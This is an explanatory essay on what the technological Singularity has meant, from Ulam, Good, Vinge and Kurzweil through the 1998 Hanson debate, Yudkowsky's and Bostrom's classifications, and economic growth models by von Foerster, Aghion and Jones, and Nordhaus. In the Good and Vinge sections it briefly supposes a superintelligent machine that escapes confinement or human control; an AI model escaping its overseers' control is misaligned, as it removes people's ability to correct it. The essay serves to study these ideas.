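# Can the Singularity be defined, and what can a person usefully model about life after it?

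## What have people meant by the Singularity?

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a supposed turning point at which technology changes human affairs beyond recognition, usually by producing minds smarter than human ones. The idea took shape among mathematicians and computer scientists in the second half of the twentieth century, spread through science fiction, and reached a wide readership in 2005 with a book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Writers disagree about what the word covers. Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and noted that some critics would rather avoid the term.

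People have still made plans around the Singularity. The best-known statement of the idea, a 1993 paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". A year later, a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*, made fun of enthusiasts who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. Yet Vinge also said, in a remark available from Elon University, that he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Planning for life after the Singularity is useful only if some of it can be known, and whether it can depends a good deal on what the speaker means by the term.

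### Before Vinge

This use of the word "singularity" goes back to a memoir of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. He wrote that the human race appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which its life could not go on in the familiar form.

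That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or make clear whose phrase it was. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines, so anyone who reads the sentence as a prophecy of artificial intelligence is adding that idea.

In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, within any distance of the point, however small. The function therefore follows no trend as it approaches the point. Ulam does not say that von Neumann had this technical sense in mind, but he recalls his friend's habit of commenting on history in mathematical language. On the next page he describes von Neumann's forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation" of the past. Analytic continuation extends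 a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot extend a function to an essential singularity.

The idea of runaway machine intelligence has a separate origin. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence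 explosion", and the term now covers any feedback loop in which smarter systems build still smarter ones.

The first step follows from the definition alone, because a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. For an explosion, each generation of machines must also be able to find the next improvement. If improvements get harder faster than the designers get smarter, the process slows down and may stall. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but people have disputed this ever since.

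Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He said very little about the world afterwards. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would use to design their successors. He did not call any of this a singularity. Current writers mostly speak of superintelligence rather than ultraintelligence. The newer term is a little looser, and means a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

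### Vinge's event

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists as the earliest known printed use. Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the piece, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. As evidence, he said that writers like him who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war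 in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge (1993) gives a fuller account in *Technological Singularity*, a paper written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He names four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

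All but the first of these routes involve people. Vinge called the work on interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification" and suspected it was the easier route, since it starts from a mind that already works. So by his definition, the smarter-than-human minds of the Singularity could include people who were once ordinary humans, which makes some difference to anyone wondering what their own position would be.

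Vinge argued from evolution that smarter minds would change everything else. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a design by whether its owner lives or dies. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would differ from present humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and they could use that speed to make even smarter minds. This is an analogy based on a single precedent, and Vinge was open about that. On what happens a month or two after the Singularity, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to".

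Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity that people often confuse. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. It could do years of thinking in what its keepers experienced as seconds, so Vinge doubted that anyone could confine it for long. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Speed alone would not produce it, since a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume only the weak kind, though he admitted that the strong kind was hard to describe precisely.

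Vinge knew Ulam's memoir and distinguished his own idea from von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress that had become very fast, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Other writers were less careful about this distinction. In April 1989 the magazine *Analog* printed a story by Marc Stiegler in which a speaker credits the idea to Vinge but defines it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. That definition leaves out smarter minds and is roughly the same as Ulam's.

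"Takeoff" is the usual name for the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard one days or months. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge said a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning signs, while in a soft one people might argue even about when it began and ended. In a 2008 interview, published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. Early human hunters must have seemed impossibly quick to the animals around them, and the Slammer worm, a piece of malicious software, had reached nearly every vulnerable computer within about twenty minutes, as he remembered the studies. But the worm was a finished program copying itself across a network, so its spread doesn't show how fast a mind can improve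 itself. Vinge said that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought a hard takeoff terribly unlikely, and that he found the prospect very frightening. A slow transition would give people time to influence the result, and perhaps to become smarter along the way.

### Kurzweil's period

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil instead calls the Singularity a "future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary of the law, people use the tools of one stage to build the next, so progress compounds. Success then draws in more money and effort, which increases the rate of growth. When one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors must at some point, another replaces it and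 growth continues.

In this account, smarter-than-human intelligence is one product of the general acceleration. In the questions and answers that accompanied the book, Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years and then far exceed it. Microscopic intelligent robots would work inside human bodies and brains, pollution and poverty would be overcome, people would live much longer, and humans would merge with their machines. He put the Singularity at 2045 and expected his readers to live through it and be enhanced by it. Vinge, by contrast, listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, and did not think it was necessarily the most frightening one.

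Both men used metaphors to explain the name, and the metaphors have caused a good deal of trouble. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry traces the word to two sources. One is mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. Take a quantity that equals 1 divided by (10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. It is 0.1 at the start, 1 after nine years and 100 shortly before the ten-year mark. At *t* = 10 the formula requires dividing by zero, so it has no value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth never reaches one. A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger after ten years, and still finite after a thousand.

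The other place is the centre of a black hole, where the theory of gravity predicts that matter collapses into a volume so small that the equations again run to infinity. Around the centre is the event horizon, a surface that light cannot escape from inside. Comparing the Singularity to the centre is different from comparing it to the horizon. The theory itself fails at the centre, but it still works at the horizon, where the only problem is that an outside observer cannot see in.

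Vinge's 1983 article compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, while Kurzweil compared it to the event horizon. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) said that he had never meant a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon was difficult rather than impossible. Vinge told his 2005 audience that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, he said, it is a place where the rules profoundly change and what comes beyond is less knowable than what came before. Sandberg could find few people, if any, who thought it plausible that progress would literally become infinite. It is true that nothing in the real world grows without limit, but this is a very weak objection to Vinge or Kurzweil because neither meant literal infinity.

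The robotics researcher Hans Moravec raised a better objection at that 1982 conference. He agreed with everything Vinge was telling him except the word "Singularity". Moravec said the transition would be smooth and quite intelligible to somebody taking part, and he intended to "ride that curve". Physicists similarly say that a traveller falling into a large black hole notices nothing special when crossing its event horizon. If the comparison holds, the Singularity is a horizon whose location depends on who is looking and from where.

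### The 1998 exchange

Five years after the NASA paper, the economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of the idea because he felt that conversations about it wandered so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. For Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment. Good, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but did not contribute. Thirteen people did contribute, including Hanson. The others were the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick; the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More; the physicist Michael Nielsen; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence; and Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Vinge replied to them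 all, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for enthusiasts of radical technology. An anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted contributions by eight of the participants as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

People disagreed about how fast the change would be. Max More accepted that machines would reach the human level but saw no reason why they should then leap far beyond it, or why the world should change within weeks if they did. He argued that superintelligent minds would still have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and institutions, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson questioned the feedback loop itself, arguing that designers make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get smarter.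 Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the final stage might take a fraction of a second.

The sharper disagreement was over whether humans could know anything about what would come after the Singularity. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson and Nielsen both rejected this, and Bostrom regretted that anyone had made unpredictability part of the definition. Most of these critics accepted that machines could have such minds but objected to the claim that the future after them was unknowable. This surprised Vinge, because his audiences had usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

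Vinge (1998) gave some ground in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson had already said in a post of 7 September that he found it hard to object much to that wording. He wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word.

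## Can one definition cover all the uses?

Hanson and Vinge came close to agreeing about "unknowable", but nobody in the 1998 exchange settled what "Singularity" should mean. Definitions have multiplied since then, and *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists seventeen of them on one page.

People who accept a useful definition of the Singularity should mostly agree, given a description of some future year, on whether one has happened by then. The definition should also leave open what the consequences are. Economists often define a recession as two successive quarters of falling output, so they can investigate whether recessions put people out of work, which they couldn't do if job losses were part of the definition.

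A definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* has this fault. It describes the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasting perhaps a decade at most, with outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". Anyone who adopts this definition can no longer ask whether people could foresee life after the Singularity. If superintelligent machines arrived and someone had foreseen the results quite well, the event would not count as a Singularity.

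A definition can also make a prediction true by wording alone. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that superintelligence will arrive unless obstacles he called "defeaters" prevent it. If he had defined a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, his claim would have been true whatever happened. He therefore limited the term to obstacles, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention, that stop intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create other intelligent systems.

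### Three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky made the best-known attempt to sort the uses of "Singularity". He described three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The first school is Accelerating Change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate. Its core claim is that technology changes faster and faster because it builds on itself, while people expect the future to bring only about as much change as the past did. Its strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence and other technologies will arrive.

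Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all technical and social progress so far, and that the future will then differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level.

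The Intelligence Explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim extends Good's feedback loop to any technology that improves intelligence, such as links between brains and computers. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

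According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support each other. He does not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If technology speeds up its own progress, tools for improving intelligence should arrive sooner than most people expect. Smarter minds should then make better tools, including ones for improving minds, which would add a new source of acceleration. And if new kinds of minds do the inventing, the results should differ from anything human brains have produced. A person can believe all three claims without contradiction.

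The strong claims are much harder to combine. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, and machines pass the human level long before then. On the strong Event Horizon claim, the forecast is worthless after that point, because it requires guessing what superhuman minds will do. On the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the forecast growth is far too slow, because it is based on the pace of human engineers. If a doubling of speed takes two years of work, and the workers are programs running on the chips, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months.

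The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not explain why. The Intelligence Explosion claim is that smarter minds will build still smarter ones until they reach physical limits. Nobody could predict that if the behaviour of smarter minds were absolutely unpredictable, as the Event Horizon claim holds.

Someone who believes in smooth curves could avoid the conflict by ending the curve where machines reach the human level. Kurzweil cannot do this, because his 2045 date for the Singularity depends on the curve continuing for about fifteen years past that level.

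So a definition that combined the three strong claims would describe something close to impossible. A definition that combined the core claims would be consistent, but it could not classify many cases, because the core claims leave open how fast the change must be and how strange its results must be.

Yudkowsky complained that most other definitions had no separate premises and conclusions. He cited an old Extropian FAQ, which defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. It's fair to expect separate premises and conclusions from a theory, but that is too much to ask of a definition. Economists find the definition of a recession useful, for example, even though it contains no argument.

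### One word, several claims

Bostrom had made a similar division in the 1998 exchange, between three things that "the singularity" might refer to. Verticality is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds smarter than human ones. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up so that people would not talk past one another.

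He then discussed two cases of his own involving nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. With nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he thought progress would be very fast by present standards. But he did not think there would be a singularity, because the design problems would be huge and it would take several years before most things were made this way. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there might still be a singularity, because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. Both judgments depend on the speed of change, but the speed of manufacturing would not matter to someone who, like Vinge, sees smarter minds as the essence of the singularity.

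Nielsen also counted three hypotheses in Vinge's idea, but different ones. The first was that AIs would come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered. He doubted this, because a superintelligent machine might be interested in things that people do not compete for. He noted that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Bostrom's list does not include dominance, so a superintelligence that left people alone would satisfy Bostrom's second heading but not Nielsen's first hypothesis.

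Sandberg offered another division at about the same time, which Broderick reported in his comment. In a "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. An "Inflexion Point" is the moment when the growth of technology begins to slow. A "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which things become too strange for present people to predict or understand. Sandberg's web page, the Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, states that there is "no clear definition" and gives two. One combines unimaginably fast change with the end of ordinary humanity, and the other is the Extropians' moment of fastest development.

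Sandberg's later list of nine meanings is longer mainly because it divides the subject more finely. It separates accelerating change from self-improving technology, and an intelligence explosion from the mere emergence of superintelligence. It adds a shift to new forms of organization, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and literally infinite progress, and it keeps the prediction horizon and the inflexion point. Sandberg picks out three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These nearly match Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's groups, but Sandberg cites both of them, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent one would be.

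Some of the nine meanings are incompatible. If technological growth peaks in 2060 and then slows, someone who defines the Singularity as the inflexion point would say it happens in 2060, while someone who defines it as progress becoming infinite would say the slowdown rules it out. Only a definition as loose as "a very big change" would cover both.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" and says that he uses only the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense does not require a "speed explosion", in which ever faster machines design still faster ones. Speed and intelligence can grow separately, and Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

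He also defines three stages. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades after AI, and AI++ within decades after AI+. A critic can reject any of these steps, or the underlying assumption that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across systems. A definition should allow such specific objections, but his leaves out a good deal. If human engineers built an AI++ without a chain of machines improving machines, it would not be a singularity in his core sense.

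Two years later, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter replied to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and agreed with him on nearly everything. But Hutter defined a singularity as an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time. He would call Chalmers's singularity an "intelligence explosion", because an "intelligence singularity" in his sense would need infinite intelligence. So although the two shared a view of the future, they would have given different answers to the question "Will there be a singularity?"

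Hutter also asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither those inside it nor those outside experience one. In his example, a society of programs runs inside a computer that keeps getting faster. If everything inside speeds up equally, the programs may notice nothing. People outside cannot follow the activity, and it may come to look like random noise to them. The question matters less if the definition refers to what the systems can do rather than what anyone notices.

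The Sapience Project, a London think tank, made the most ambitious attempt at a single definition. Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition distinguishes some real positions. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, superintelligence would be no more important than earlier increases in complexity.

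But Eden gets this agreement partly by letting each ingredient mean several things, so two people could accept all three and still expect quite different things. The quantity that accelerates may be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output, or the flow of energy through a system. The discontinuity may be a turning point in history, a limit on what people can foresee, or the failure of IQ as a measure of very capable minds. The turning point may last a few hours or several decades.

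Acceleration is not strictly necessary for a Singularity either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so machines eventually surpass people without accelerating. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice small differences in intelligence near their own level but miss larger ones far below it.

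Eden adds that the formula covers two very different scenarios. In one, the superintelligent minds are machines, which could threaten human existence. In the other, they are people who have merged with technology and may have overcome disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing these up. The two scenarios could still overlap in their effects, since machines might also cure diseases and enhanced people might treat everyone else badly.

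### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the disagreements easier to see. In the first, superintelligent machines exist, but the world economy still grows by 3% a year, perhaps because governments confine the machines to a few laboratories. In the second, no human or artificial mind is above the present human level, but the economy grows by 30% a year. At that rate it becomes nearly fourteen times larger in ten years, compared with about a third larger at 3%. In the third, machines become superintelligent and human life changes beyond recognition, but the process takes fifty years.

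| Meaning of "Singularity" | Superintelligence with 3% growth | 30% growth, no mind above human level | Change spread over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast technological change | No, if growth is the measure | Yes | Unclear |
| Creation of superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (Chalmers) | Only if a chain of smarter systems led to it | No | Only if a chain of smarter systems led to it |
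| Prediction horizon | Depends on what one wants to predict | Depends on what one wants to predict | Depends on what one wants to predict |
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (Eden) | Probably not | No | Yes, if progress sped up |
| Four-part definition (Transpolitica) | Probably not | No | No, it takes too long |

No column has the same answer in every row. Writers have also disagreed about the fifty-year case. Vinge counts a soft takeoff as one way the Singularity could happen. More wrote in 1998 that large gains in intelligence spread over years or decades would be rapid by historical standards but would not make a "discontinuous singularity". If the change took fifty years, he and Vinge could agree about every event in those years and still disagree about whether the Singularity had come.

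The word can be used even more broadly. Vinge recalled that an audience member at the 1982 conference said one version of the Singularity, in which humanity and its machines together form a kind of superorganism, had happened centuries ago.

### Dropping the word

In his message of 16 September 1998, Vinge also wrote that his idea did not specify or restrict what the world would be like after superhuman intelligence. The same day, Hanson gave up trying to keep the debate to Vinge's concept. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. In Hanson's reading, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to defend them.

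Hanson's complaint about the debate was reasonable, because he wanted an analysis he could examine and did not get one, but it is a weaker objection to the definition. Vinge still named a cause, the creation of superhuman intelligence, and that is enough to tell the first two test cases apart. A definition should leave the later world unspecified. But a definition this thin is not evidence that the changes will be sudden, or even that they will be large.

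Bostrom eventually stopped using "singularity" for his own argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up an almost religious air of technological utopia. He preferred to write about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site about the dangers of AI, people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) no longer use "singularity" much either.

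The replacement terms can be ambiguous too. "FOOM", roughly a synonym for a hard takeoff, makes many people think of a machine rewriting itself. But AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement, because ordinary work by human researchers might produce a big enough jump. Self-improvement can also be gradual. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. A newer term is an improvement only if the speaker adds the details that the old one left out.

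The best defence of the word "Singularity" is a comparison with "Industrial Revolution". Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, and some doubt that such a gradual change should be called a revolution. It may not be over either. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the farming economy doubled in size about every 909 years and that an industrial economy doubles about every 6.3 years, but in Hanson's model the present world economy is still a mixture of the two. The difference is still unmistakable. By Bostrom's figures, the economy around 5000 BC took about two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, and it now takes about ninety minutes. People can use the term and ask what caused the change without first fixing a starting date.

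The comparison with the Industrial Revolution answers the objection that the Singularity has no precise boundaries. A soft takeoff could be real even if nobody could name the year it began. The comparison helps less with the disagreement over what the term means, because the Industrial Revolution has already happened. People who argue about its causes can point to the same mills, railways and output figures, whatever definitions they prefer. People who argue about the Singularity have only descriptions, which refer to different events. If one of those events takes place, people may well settle on a meaning by pointing at it, but that doesn't help anyone who has to plan beforehand.

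"Singularity" has meaning, since most rows in the table have a definite answer for at least one case. Each sense is vague, as "tall" is, but this does little harm. Ambiguity is a bigger problem, because defining the word as fast change and defining it as the creation of superintelligence lead to opposite answers in the first two cases. Unlike the river and lender senses of "bank", the senses of "Singularity" are close enough that a writer can move between them without noticing. Vinge wrote in 1993 of "a point where our old models must be discarded", which could mean that the world will change or that people will be unable to understand it. Evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

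The remedy is for writers to say which claim they mean. In *the singularity overview and framework* (2012), a philosophical blogger proposed dividing the subject into theses so that people can support, study and dispute each one separately. Suppose someone hears that the Singularity will come by 2045 and wonders whether to keep paying into a pension. If the claim is that the economy will grow by 30% a year, they need to know who will own the new wealth and what savings will earn. If it is that machines will outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, they first need to know how long they can expect to earn a salary. If it is that nobody can predict anything after 2045, the claim gives them no more reason to stop the payments than to increase them.

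## Can it be measured, and has it begun?

Some definitions of the Singularity include a number, so people can check them against data. Most concern how fast something grows, such as world population, economic output or the abilities of machines. They may require growth above some threshold, growth that keeps speeding up, or growth that reaches infinity on a definite date.

### Growth that reaches infinity

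The equation for ordinary exponential growth is dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity, k is a constant and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.02 a year. Then x grows by 2% a year whatever its size, doubles about every 35 years, and is 2.7 times its original size after 50 years.

Squaring the x on the right-hand side gives dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is now kx, so it rises with x. Growth still starts at 2% a year, but it reaches 4% when x has doubled. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. This infinite series of doubling times adds up to 50 years, so x becomes infinite in year 50. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and year 50 is its finite-time singularity.

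| Year | Exponential growth: size | Hyperbolic growth: size | Hyperbolic growth: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |

After ten years the two quantities differ by only about 2%, which is less than the error in most historical statistics. Early data therefore can't show which kind of growth is under way, and once later data can, little time is left to act.

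Any power of x above 1, not just the square, leads to infinity in a finite time, though the date may be very distant. With x to the power 1.1 and the same starting values, the singularity comes in year 500.

No real population or economy can become infinite, so it must stop following the curve before the predicted date. Anyone who forecasts with such an equation has to ask when that will happen and why.

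### The equation for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known finite-time singularity in *Science* in November 1960. They argued that a larger human population may grow faster, because people communicate and cooperate and so may be better at overcoming hazards when there are more of them. Biologists often assume that crowding slows the growth of animal populations, because animals compete for food and space.

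They put this idea into an equation and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7%. The population given by the equation becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years. The three also calculated that Charlemagne could have found the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the equation and the data of their own times.

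TIME reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to control population growth, and they proposed an average family of just over two children. But the equation matched actual population growth well for decades. Umpleby lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes that the population was still ahead of the equation's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the supposed doomsday.

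The physics website that published *End of the world in 2026?* later added newer data, which show that the real population fell behind the curve around 2000 and that the gap then widened quickly. The equation gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and 179 billion for November 2025. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

The website's explanation is that the equation has no limit on resources. Such a limit would have stopped the growth eventually, but falling birth rates slowed it first. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, points out that population growth began to slow in the 1960s. Until then, more people had led to more inventions, which led to more food, which led to more people. As countries grew richer, however, parents had fewer children even though they could have fed more, so more food no longer led to more people. The population had been ahead of the equation's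 curve, so it took a few decades to fall behind it.

Alexander adds that artificial intelligence might repair the loop by turning money into researchers. Inventions would make money, which would pay for more machines that do research, and those machines would make more inventions, without people needing to have more children. So the failure of von Foerster's equation is not good evidence against an explosion driven by AI. It does show that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail within a few decades because a link in the loop behind it has changed.

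### Two types of growth explosion

Economists have built similar loops into their models of output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite on every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Steady growth, even at 30% a year, is neither type because the rate isn't rising.

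They place Kurzweil's Singularity in Type I and Vinge's, apparently, in Type II, although Vinge did not mean literal infinity.

A Type I explosion can happen if machines do every task in the production of goods. People invest part of the output in more machines, which produce more output without more workers. If machines never wore out, the growth rate would be g + sA, where g is the yearly rate at which technology improves, s is the share of output invested, and A is the yearly output from each unit of capital. Suppose g is 2%, s is 20% and A starts at 0.1. Output then grows by 4% a year at first. As technology improves, A doubles about every 35 years, so growth reaches 6% after 35 years, 10% after 70 and 18% after 105. An economy could therefore be in a Type I explosion for most of a human lifetime before anyone found the growth rate extraordinary.

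A Type II explosion can happen if machines do all the research too. In the simplest version, dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), where A is now the stock of ideas and φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, old ideas help enough for the growth rate to keep rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is below zero, the growth rate falls because each new idea is harder to find.

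A Type II explosion doesn't always require full automation. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, and φ is one half in a slightly different version of the equation. In the model, the explosion then follows if a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. Charles Jones later added a note to the chapter saying that the last step of the proof was wrong but that Phil Trammell had found a correct one, so the result stands. But it depends on machines being able to make up for a shortage of human work. If every task is essential and one task cannot easily replace another, the tasks left to people limit the growth of the whole economy.

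Aghion and colleagues also model a superintelligence that improves itself. Intelligence explodes if φ is above zero, but output may not, because making most things also involves physical tasks, and even infinite intelligence does not automatically speed those up. Output explodes only if the machine can also find ways to keep improving physical work.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus examined whether an economic Singularity was near in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), defining it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Cheap computing is not enough to cause it. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but US productivity growth was slower at the end of that period than in the 1950s. Production still needs labour, energy and materials, and consumers still need things that computing can't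 provide, such as food.

For Nordhaus, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily computing can replace those other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, until computing takes up nearly the whole budget. Since computers can help produce more computers, growth then speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share of the budget shrinks, and further improvements in computing eventually have little effect. In one of his simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

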